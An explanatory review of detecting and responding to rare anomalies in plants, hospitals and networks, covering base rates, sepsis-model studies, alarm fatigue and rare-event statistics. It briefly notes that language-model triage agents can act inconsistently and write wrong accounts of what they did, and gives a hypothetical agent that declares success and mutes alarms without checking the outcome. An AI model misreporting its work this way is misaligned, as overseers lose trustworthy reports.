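# Detecting and responding to rare anomalies: autonomous agents in industry, medicine and cybersecurity

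## What is a rare anomaly, and what must an agent do about one?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from the normal behaviour of whatever produced them. Statisticians were writing about it in the nineteenth century, often with the aim of discarding odd values before computing an average. In many uses today, people want to find the anomaly itself, such as an overheating reactor, a change in a patient's heart rhythm, or an employee's account that starts copying files at three in the morning.

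Some software that looks for such events now also responds to them. An agent here is a system that observes, decides and acts with little or no human approval of each step. Nearly everything an agent observes in a plant or a network is routine. The hard part of its job is handling rare anomalies, which are harmful events so infrequent that the records contain few or no examples of their kind.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes anomaly detection in an early list of open problems in machine learning safety. Hendrycks and colleagues took as their model the organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. To be useful there, a detector would have to catch most real hazards with few false alarms, since operators stop heeding a system that keeps raising them. It could trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the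 case for a person. It should also help to locate the origin of the anomaly and distinguish a nuisance from a hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the central difficulty was that models' learned internal representations work badly for kinds of anomaly not seen before. At the time, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise.

### Odd values, odd contexts, odd sequences

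In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) define anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. They sort anomalies into three forms, whose names are still in general use.

A *point anomaly* is a single value that is unusual compared with all the others. If a reactor normally runs between 120 and 125 °C, a reading of 160 °C is a point anomaly, and recognizing it doesn't require knowing the time of day or the previous reading.

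A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only because of the circumstances in which it occurs. A heart rate of 130 beats per minute is unremarkable in a ward patient exercising with a physiotherapist but worrying if the same patient is asleep. A detector cannot tell these cases apart from the heart rate alone, so it also needs a record of what the patient was doing.

A *collective anomaly* is a group or sequence that is unusual as a whole, although its members may be ordinary. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log in which a buffer overflow (an input that overruns the memory set aside for it) is followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. Each of these events also occurs elsewhere in the log without indicating an attack, but in that order they show that an outsider broke in and copied data.

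Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, express the same ideas in terms of probability. Write p⁺(x) for the probability density of an observation x under normal behaviour. Then x is an anomaly if

p⁺(x) ≤ τ

for some small threshold τ. For a contextual anomaly, the conditional density p⁺(x | t) takes the place of p⁺(x), where t is the context. For a sequence, what counts is the joint density p⁺(x₁, …, xₛ | t), which can be tiny even when every single xⱼ is quite likely by itself.

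People know p⁺ exactly in only a few cases, such as physical laws, so a detector usually has to estimate it from records of normal operation. The definition identifies anomalies only by how improbable they are, so somebody still has to work out whether they are dangerous.

The form of an anomaly also depends on how engineers represent the data. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) gives the example of a series that suddenly shifts to a new level. No individual reading is anomalous, so the shift is a collective anomaly. If engineers subtract each reading from the next, the shift becomes one extreme value, which a very simple detector can find. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that some researchers do not separate contextual from collective anomalies in time series, because both depend on neighbouring readings.

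### Rare, new, or only apparently wrong

An event can be rare in practice and still belong to a well-known type. The standard example is the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel proposed in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) describes it as a widely used benchmark. According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), it has five major units, 52 process variables and 20 predefined faults, including sticking valves and a slow drift in the reaction kinetics. A real plant might go years without one of these faults, but the simulator can quickly produce many examples of it.

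The label "unknown", given to five of the 20 faults, can mislead. The causes of these faults are undisclosed, but the dataset includes their data, so a detector can learn their patterns like any others. It has no data to learn from if a kind of fault has never been recorded. Known faults don't always leave a usable trace either. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, as is common practice, because they produce no observable change in the mean or variance of the measurements.

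In *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues (2003) ask that a system facing a kind of event never recorded before at least recognise it as new, and not classify it as a known malfunction or normal operation. This is difficult because, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a classifier that learned a fixed list of categories can place an unfamiliar case in one of them with high confidence. In a plant, it could label a new type of leak "sticking valve", and the maintenance crew could be sent to the wrong end of the site.

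Then there are departures from normal that call for no emergency response, or for a different one.

Harmless novelty is the most common nuisance, such as a new product recipe, a new drug protocol, or a software update that makes every laptop contact an unfamiliar server. Ruff and colleagues distinguish novelties from anomalies and outliers using the example of cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty, which calls for updating the model of what cats look like. The mathematics of detecting all three is essentially the same, so an agent cannot tell from a low p⁺(x) which it has found.

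Sensor error is a fault in the instrument, which may stick at one value, read consistently too high, or go out of range. Engineers detect it through redundancy, as Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe. They can install a second instrument or compute the expected reading from other measurements and the known physics of the process. The difference between the measured and computed values is the *residual*, which should stay near zero. If a thermometer reads 160 °C while the heat balance gives 123 °C, engineers suspect the thermometer first. When a control loop relies on a faulty sensor, the error can push the plant itself outside its operating limits.

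Drift is a change over time in what is normal, and it is the hardest of these to distinguish from a real fault. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues want a diagnostic system to adapt to changes in raw material quality or production volume, but also to catch malfunctions such as the gradual fouling of a heat exchanger. Both can appear as slow movements in the readings. A detector that never adapts will raise an alarm whenever the supplier changes, but adapting to every slow change would make it treat fouling as normal. The data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart, so the detector also needs knowledge of the process.

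### From alarm to checked result

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe the full task of handling an abnormal event in a process plant as detecting it in time, diagnosing its cause, and then choosing and taking actions that return the plant to a safe state. In 2003 they reported that people still did this work largely by hand, in plants where operators might face readings from 1,500 variables every few seconds.

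Diagnosis means finding the cause of a symptom. High temperature in a reactor, for example, can come from a failed coolant pump or a failed controller, which need different repairs. The agent must then weigh its options, including escalation, which means passing the case to a person. After acting, it must check that the action had its intended effect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance for computer networks, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends much the same sequence, including monitoring restored systems to confirm that they work normally. The order can vary. Containment, such as cutting an infected computer off from the network, often comes before diagnosis because it limits the damage before anyone knows the cause.

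A hypothetical case shows how an agent can detect and diagnose a fault correctly and still fail to fix it. The agent supervises the cooling of a reactor that gives off heat. The coolant pump begins to fail, and the detector raises an alarm forty seconds later, when the temperature has risen by only two degrees. The agent compares the pump's current with the coolant flow and correctly identifies the pump as the cause. It then starts the standby pump, as an experienced operator would, but the valve behind that pump has stuck shut and no water flows. The agent receives the signal "pump running", treats this as success, closes the alarm and mutes repeat alarms for fifteen minutes. By the time the alarm returns, the reactor is venting through its relief valve.

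In this case, the agent detected the anomaly, diagnosed it and chose a response correctly. The action failed for a mechanical reason, and the check failed because the agent looked at the pump instead of the temperature. The system would still have earned full marks on a test of detection alone. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

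Checks can also fail on networks. Nelson and colleagues consider the size of an incident one of the hardest things to establish, and warn that a superficial search can let an attack continue indefinitely on machines nobody examined.

### Scoring a detector

Most published results concern detection and are based on a *confusion matrix*, a table of counts that compares the alarms with the truth. Here is one for an invented detector and 1,000 cases.

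| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True anomaly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal case | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm. In this table it is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true anomalies, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A well-run plant would have a far lower base rate, and precision falls steeply as the base rate falls.

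All these numbers except the base rate depend on the threshold. A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half. For example, if two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

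A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but it doesn't show whether any single threshold gives an acceptable number of alarms per day, which is what matters in the control room. Readers should also check which class a paper counts as positive. Yang and colleagues, for instance, describe an evaluation that treats normal cases as the positives, so "recall" means the share of normal cases correctly classified as normal.

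The table also omits time, so an alarm that arrives after the explosion still counts as one of the 90. *Detection delay*, the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm, therefore needs its own measurement. Shortening it tends to raise the false-alarm rate. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that a system tuned to respond quickly to abrupt failures also responds to noise.

### Three kinds of system

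The simplest arrangement is a detector tied to fixed actions. Nelson and colleagues suggest several for networks, such as antivirus software that quarantines a malicious file or a rule that moves a compromised computer to an isolated network. People diagnose the problem and choose the response when they write the rule. Engineers can test each rule separately, which is a considerable advantage, but the system handles events poorly when they match no rule or the wrong one.

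A controller trained by reinforcement learning instead learns by trial and error, often in a simulation, which actions earn the most reward. In a plant, the reward might rise with product quality and drop sharply whenever the temperature passes a limit. Training produces a *policy*, a function from the current readings to the next valve settings, which may include no alarm or diagnosis. The controller responds to a failing pump because the readings have changed, and how well it responds depends heavily on whether training included anything similar.

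In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and can call tools, for example to search logs, query a sensor database, open a ticket or disconnect a machine. A conventional detector may raise the alarms, while the model does the triage, deciding whether to close or escalate each one. Such an agent can respond to events for which nobody wrote a rule, and it can write an account of what it did. But it may act differently on the same alarm from one run to the next, and its account can be wrong even when it is well written.

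### Plants, patients and networks

The same system would face quite different conditions in the three domains.

In a chemical plant, dangerous changes can take anywhere from seconds to days, and the physical process does not change in response to the detector. Most plants have an emergency shutdown, so a safe stopping state usually exists, but shutting down is expensive and the agent has to steer the plant to that state. It cannot simply stop controlling the plant. *SensorSCAN* notes, for example, that the Tennessee Eastman simulation is unstable without active control.

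A patient has no stopping state. An agent can stop an infusion, but that is a treatment decision, and the illness continues. Events unfold over minutes in a cardiac arrest and over hours or days in an infection. There is usually no adversary, but what counts as normal is unusually hard to define because, as Ruff and colleagues observe, healthy people in biomedical data often differ from one another as much as they differ from the sick.

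Company networks face intruders who alter their methods to get past existing detectors and try to make their activity look ordinary, as Chandola and colleagues describe, so last year's attacks are a poor sample of next year's. Automated attacks can spread in seconds, while recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues. Disconnecting an office computer is about the least harmful way to stop something in any of the three domains, but it is much more harmful if the computer runs a ward's monitors or a plant's valves. Industrial plants can face intruders too. In one incident that Nelson and colleagues list, an attacker uses credentials stolen from a business network to shut down or destroy industrial equipment.

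## Why does an accurate detector still raise mostly false alarms?

Suppose a detector catches 99% of anomalies and raises an alarm on only 1% of normal events. If one event in 10,000 is an anomaly, about 99% of the detector's alarms will be false, because normal events vastly outnumber anomalies. A million events include 100 anomalies, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 events are normal, and 1% of those, or 9,999, also raise an alarm. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, so the precision is just under 1%.

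Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It converts the probability of an alarm given an anomaly, which engineers can measure in a test, into the probability of an anomaly given an alarm, which the person answering the alarm wants to know. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. Anomalies that raise an alarm make up a share b·s of all events, and normal events that raise one make up a share (1 − b)·f, so

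precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which means f = b·s / (1 − b). In the example this is 0.000099, or about one in 10,000, so the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold to reach that point. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because raising it from 99% to 100% moves the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles the precision, to 1.9%.

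### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test for a rare disease, using the numbers above. He then applied the same reasoning to computer security and concluded that, contrary to earlier belief, false alarms were the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

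Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore two in 100,000 records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, even a detector that misses nothing has a precision of only 66%, and one with a more realistic sensitivity of 70% has a precision of 58%. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and the precision falls to 2%. He expected nobody to care about the alarms at that point.

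Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they contain large errors. If intrusions were ten times as common, the detector would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 to reach the same precision.

In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published detectors with this requirement. Those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some others came close to meeting it, including the best entrant in a large US military evaluation of detectors that match activity against descriptions of known attacks. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that its normal traffic varied too little to cause the false alarms a real network would. The detectors also caught far fewer attacks of kinds they had not seen before.

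When anomalies are rare, even a poor detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm. A high *negative predictive value*, the share of cases without an alarm that are normal, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good. If 3% of patients have a disease, a test that never raises an alarm has a negative predictive value of 97%.

### A sepsis model in four health systems

Hospitals can measure the base rate, which Axelsson had to guess. Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, supplies a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff see an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has set. The first version, released in 2018, did poorly in several independent tests. Epic released the second version in 2022 and counted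 731 hospitals using it by August 2025.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of them, or 3.3%. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. For comparison, Wong and colleagues chose a threshold for each health system at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

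| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate per encounter | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alerts per true alert, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

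MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Even in Oregon, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a precision of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also gave useful notice, with its first alert coming a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the onset of sepsis, depending on the site. That alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

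Two features of the study may make the results look better than they would be in use. First, the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Second, the alerts were live, so a doctor who saw one might order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as septic. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

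### Why each prediction scores worse than each patient

Precision is 13% to 26% when each encounter counts as one case and an alert counts as true if sepsis follows at any time before discharge. It is 2% to 4% when every 15-minute score counts as a separate case and an alert counts as true only if sepsis begins within four hours.

The base rate is much lower per score than per encounter. A patient who becomes septic on the third day has at most 16 scores in the last four hours before onset, and nearly 200 earlier ones on which any alert is false. Patients who never become septic add many more normal cases. By Bayes' rule, Michigan's figures imply that sepsis followed within four hours for roughly 0.2% of scores, compared with 4.1% of encounters. The false-alarm rate was also lower per score, 4% instead of 17%, but not by nearly enough to offset the lower base rate. Staff would have to evaluate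 21 to 35 alerts for each true one with a 12-hour window, and four to eight over the whole stay.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tests a model on 31,951 hospitalisations in three Massachusetts hospitals, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The model ran silently, so its alerts couldn't influence the doctors. Evaluated per patient, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% at a sensitivity of 62%, within the range that Wong and colleagues found. Evaluated per prediction, with an eight-hour window, its AUROC fell to 0.62 and its precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

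Tuttle and colleagues think the usual way of scoring patients is biased. Their per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Choosing the window this way requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which clinicians can't know in advance, and it discards earlier false alerts on patients who later became septic. Patients without sepsis also left after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm on them.

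Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC per prediction is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues report for a four-hour window. The hospitals used the model without local tuning, which probably explains part of the gap. The method may explain some of the rest. Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours, when many high scores occur, and averaged results hour by hour, so distinguishing new arrivals, who are at greater risk, from other patients raised the AUROC less.

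The breakdown by age shows how much the false-alarm rate affects precision. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet precision was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger. At the same threshold, the model raised false alarms on 32% of the older patients without sepsis and on fewer than 1% of the younger ones. It also missed about two-thirds of the younger patients who had sepsis.

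The better count depends on the decision. The figure per patient suits a decision made once, such as putting someone on a watch list. The figure per prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide at each alert whether to act now. Readers need to know which one a paper reports, and whether late alerts count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 in two Texas emergency departments and found a precision of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours but 31.4% over the whole stay. In half of the septic patients who had an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

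### What a daily budget of false alarms reveals

The Epic model's AUROC of up to 0.92 does not show what share of its alarms are false. AUROC is calculated from sensitivity, which is measured only among patients with sepsis, and the false-alarm rate, which is measured only among patients without it, so it would be the same whether half of all patients had sepsis or one in a million.

AUROC also averages sensitivity over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, although a control room can tolerate only the lowest rates. If the limit is 0.1%, the rates below it contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC. A detector that caught no anomalies until its false-alarm rate passed that limit, and all of them just above it, would still have an AUROC of 0.999.

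A detector's catch rate at a given false-alarm rate limits how high its AUROC can be, so published figures can be checked against each other. *RankShift* (2026) reports that a detector for computer logs had an AUROC of 0.983 on one dataset but caught only 21% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and presents this as an example of good ranking with poor detection. But a detector with that catch rate and false-alarm rate cannot have an AUROC above 0.964, so the two results cannot describe the same scores on the same cases.

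A detector with a middling AUROC can raise thousands of false alarms an hour. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines detectors for surveillance video at ten frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. Even on footage from the dataset used for training, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, or almost three-quarters of all frames. A working system would merge consecutive frames into one alarm, so a guard would face fewer interruptions, but merging cannot help much when the detector flags most of the footage.

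An alternative is to decide how many false alarms people can handle, then measure what the detector catches within that limit. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) did this for 11 industrial detectors. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Both rates look small on an AUROC plot, but they would give an operator quite different workloads.

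Blakely added simulated cyberattacks to normal recordings from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Each disturbance came in four strengths. The main results use the second, which exceeds normal variation but would not trigger a simple limit alarm. At three false alarms a day, the best of the older statistical methods flagged essentially every disturbed reading in six of the seven attacks on the simulator and in seven of the nine on the real loop. Neither of the two neural networks flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings in any attack on the loop, although one had caught a slow sensor drift perfectly on the simulator. No detector caught an attack that replayed old readings in place of live ones.

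These percentages count readings, so a low one does not always mean that an attack goes unnoticed. An hour contains 120 readings, so a detector that flags 6% of them would raise about seven alarms an hour, while chance would produce about one every eight hours. The budget may be somewhat optimistic, since Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data. A detector that raises few alarms isn't necessarily a good one. A plain limit alarm in the same study raised no false alarms but missed almost everything until the disturbances became severe.

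### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to answer them slowly, carelessly or not at all. In an often-quoted 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, security teams reported receiving 4,484 alerts a day, said they could not deal with 67% of them, and judged 83% to be false. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites the survey and gives another often-quoted figure, that 85% to 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings are invalid.

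An actual count also found mostly false alarms. It is stronger evidence than staff estimates published by a vendor, which has an interest in large numbers. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single detection system on a company's 44 application servers. An attack they staged caused 1,866 of these, and the other 13,000 or so were false.

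How people change their behaviour in response to false alarms is harder to establish. Axelsson looked for experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate and found none, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. From these he judged that most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He also mentioned old advice to burglars to tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

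*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring fatigue by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision and by how far an analyst's accuracy has fallen since the start of the shift. The survey's evidence for the second measure comes from analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners. So there is good evidence that false alarms dominate, but much less on how far they reduce analysts' accuracy. Some of the neglect may be sensible. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, analysts learn to ignore types of alert that ordinary local activity explains.

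It also matters whether people tire of the number of false alarms or of their proportion. Three false alarms a day is a light workload, but if a real anomaly occurs once a month and raises one alarm, about 90 false alarms will accompany it, and the precision is again close to 1%. Axelsson believed that low precision would teach people to ignore alarms even when they had time to investigate every one. If he was right, limiting the number of false alarms will not by itself keep people responding to them.

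A detector can still be worth having when most of its alarms are false. In *Transforming sepsis management*, Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) review another sepsis model, TREWS, and report that about 27% of its alerts were correct. They credit it with lower mortality in a large prospective study, but note that an evaluation of its effect on treatment times had no comparison group without the system. They also cite a meta-analysis that linked automated sepsis warnings in general with fewer hospital deaths. A doctor may reasonably answer an alarm that is probably false, because checking a patient who turns out to be well takes a few minutes, but an agent that shuts down a reactor on the same odds would be much harder to defend.

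### Remedies and what they cost

Raising the alert threshold can reduce the share of false alarms, but it also discards some true alerts. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), reviewers judged 66% of the alerts with high anomaly scores to be true, compared with 25% of those with low scores.

Another way to raise precision is to test again. If a second detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate checks every alarm in the opening example, precision rises from 1% to about 50%, while sensitivity falls only to 98%. This gain depends on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second detector, such as a faulty sensor that both of them read, precision reaches only 1.9%. A useful second test therefore needs a different source of evidence, such as another instrument or a person at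 the bedside.

Wong and colleagues suggest having nurses check alerts by screening patients at the bedside. If a nurse confirmed 90% of the true alerts at Michigan and 20% of the false ones, precision would rise from 13% to 40%, but sensitivity would fall from 60% to 54% and every flagged patient would wait for the nurse. In security, the remedy is sometimes just to wait, although this also gives an intruder more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies under which a system waits before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

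Pooling weak signals is popular in security centres, where people or, increasingly, language-model agents triage alerts. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic each have many innocent explanations, but malware becomes more likely if all three appear on the same computer within a day. Some companies report large gains from pooling, and at one the share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues, who regard such reports as anecdotal, tested the idea on eight sets of alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, the number of alerts and alert types around it, and whether it recurred on a schedule, as harmless automated tasks often do. Ranking by the combined score gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Analysts can work down such a ranking from the top until they run out of time.

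But the best version looked at alerts both before and after the one it was scoring. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. Most of the benefit therefore comes from waiting for later alerts. A one-hour window centred on an alert needs another 30 minutes of data, and a one-day window needs 12 hours, which may be longer than the attack. Pooling also ranks noisy attacks higher, so an intruder who triggers one rule once may end up near the bottom of the list.

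Hospitals often silence repeat alerts instead. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further alerts on a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that a similar rule lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the rule can then block alerts during the hours when a warning would matter. The cooling agent in the earlier reactor example made the same mistake when it muted its repeat alarms. But the drop to 0.53 may overstate the harm on a ward, because a nurse who has seen the first alert may already be watching the patient.

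An eight-hour silence ends by itself, but security teams also write permanent exceptions into their detection rules, for instance to stop alerts about a backup program whose activity looks like data theft. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate in rule collections and persist. Each exception removes a known source of false alarms, but an attacker who can imitate the backup program, for example, will not raise an alarm either.

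## Why is training data on rare events so limited?

Engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on normal records, which every plant, hospital and network has in abundance. But they need records of a particular failure to train the detector to recognize it or to measure the detector's sensitivity to it. A well-run site may have no such records, and accumulating some can take centuries.

### What a clean record proves

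Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no event at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the largest p still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated 300 times without cutting a bile duct can be confident only that the risk is below one in 100.

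Suppose a plant's owner wants to show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million operating hours. That takes three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years at one plant. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 541 years. A hundred plants could run for a total of three million hours in less than three and a half years, but their hours can be combined only if the failure is equally likely at all of them, which is doubtful when they differ in age and maintenance. Even after three million hours without a failure, the owner would still have no example of the failure to train on.

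The rule gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody observed in the trials look more frequent than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends including whatever else is known about the event. For a pump, that might be the failure rate of similar pumps elsewhere, but there is no comparable data for a kind of event that nobody has imagined.

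### Failures are rare in simulations too

A simulator can run faster than a real plant, but it also spends most of its time on uneventful operation. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive how accurate a simulated failure rate will be. If the true probability of failure is p and engineers make n independent runs, the share of runs that fail has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives

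relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

When p is small, this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 simulated failures, however rare the failure is. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which take a single computer more than three years at one second per run. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by steering the simulation towards dangerous conditions and correcting the estimate for this afterwards.

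With too few samples, the estimated probability of a rare event is usually zero and occasionally far too high. In a structural engineering example from *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026), the true failure probability was about 1.5 in 100,000. Of 30 simulations with 4,000 samples each, 29 contained no failures, which gave an estimate of zero. The other contained one failure, which gave an estimate of one in 4,000, about 17 times the true value.

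### The curse of rarity

Rarity also interferes with learning, as Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. At each step, the training software computes a correction for each example and applies the average. Liu and Feng consider problems in which only a small share of the examples, such as crashes and near misses, contribute anything useful to that average. The corrections from ordinary examples cancel out in the long run, but in any finite set they cancel only partly and leave noise in the average.

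Liu and Feng prove that leaving the ordinary examples out of the sum doesn't change the expected correction but reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical examples. The variance result assumes that corrections are typically as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. If one example in a million is critical, the variance falls at least a millionfold and the noise at least a thousandfold.

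For instance, suppose that 100 out of 100 million examples are critical, and that the critical ones all require the same correction. An estimate of the correction from those 100 alone has an error of about 10%, for the same reason as in the simulations above. With the ordinary examples included, the noise is about 100 times as large as the correction. Getting the error back to 10% would take 100 trillion examples in the same proportions, and adding only ordinary examples would increase the error.

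As Liu and Feng acknowledge, the assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Once the network handles ordinary cases well, its corrections on them should shrink, so a factor of a million is probably closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

Training only on critical examples is difficult because somebody has to identify them. According to Liu and Feng, the network needs both crashes and near misses, in which the car avoided a crash. Parts of a crash recording may also be ordinary driving that contains nothing useful. Similarly, the most valuable records in a chemical plant may come from the days when an operator noticed a failing pump in time, and a company that files reports only on accidents will not have them.

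### Rebalancing the data and correcting the scores

*Class imbalance* means that one category of training examples greatly outnumbers another. A detector trained on such data can be right almost every time by labeling everything normal. Liu and Feng note that most research on imbalance in image recognition deals with ratios of around 100 to 1, while in driving the ratio may be a million to 1.

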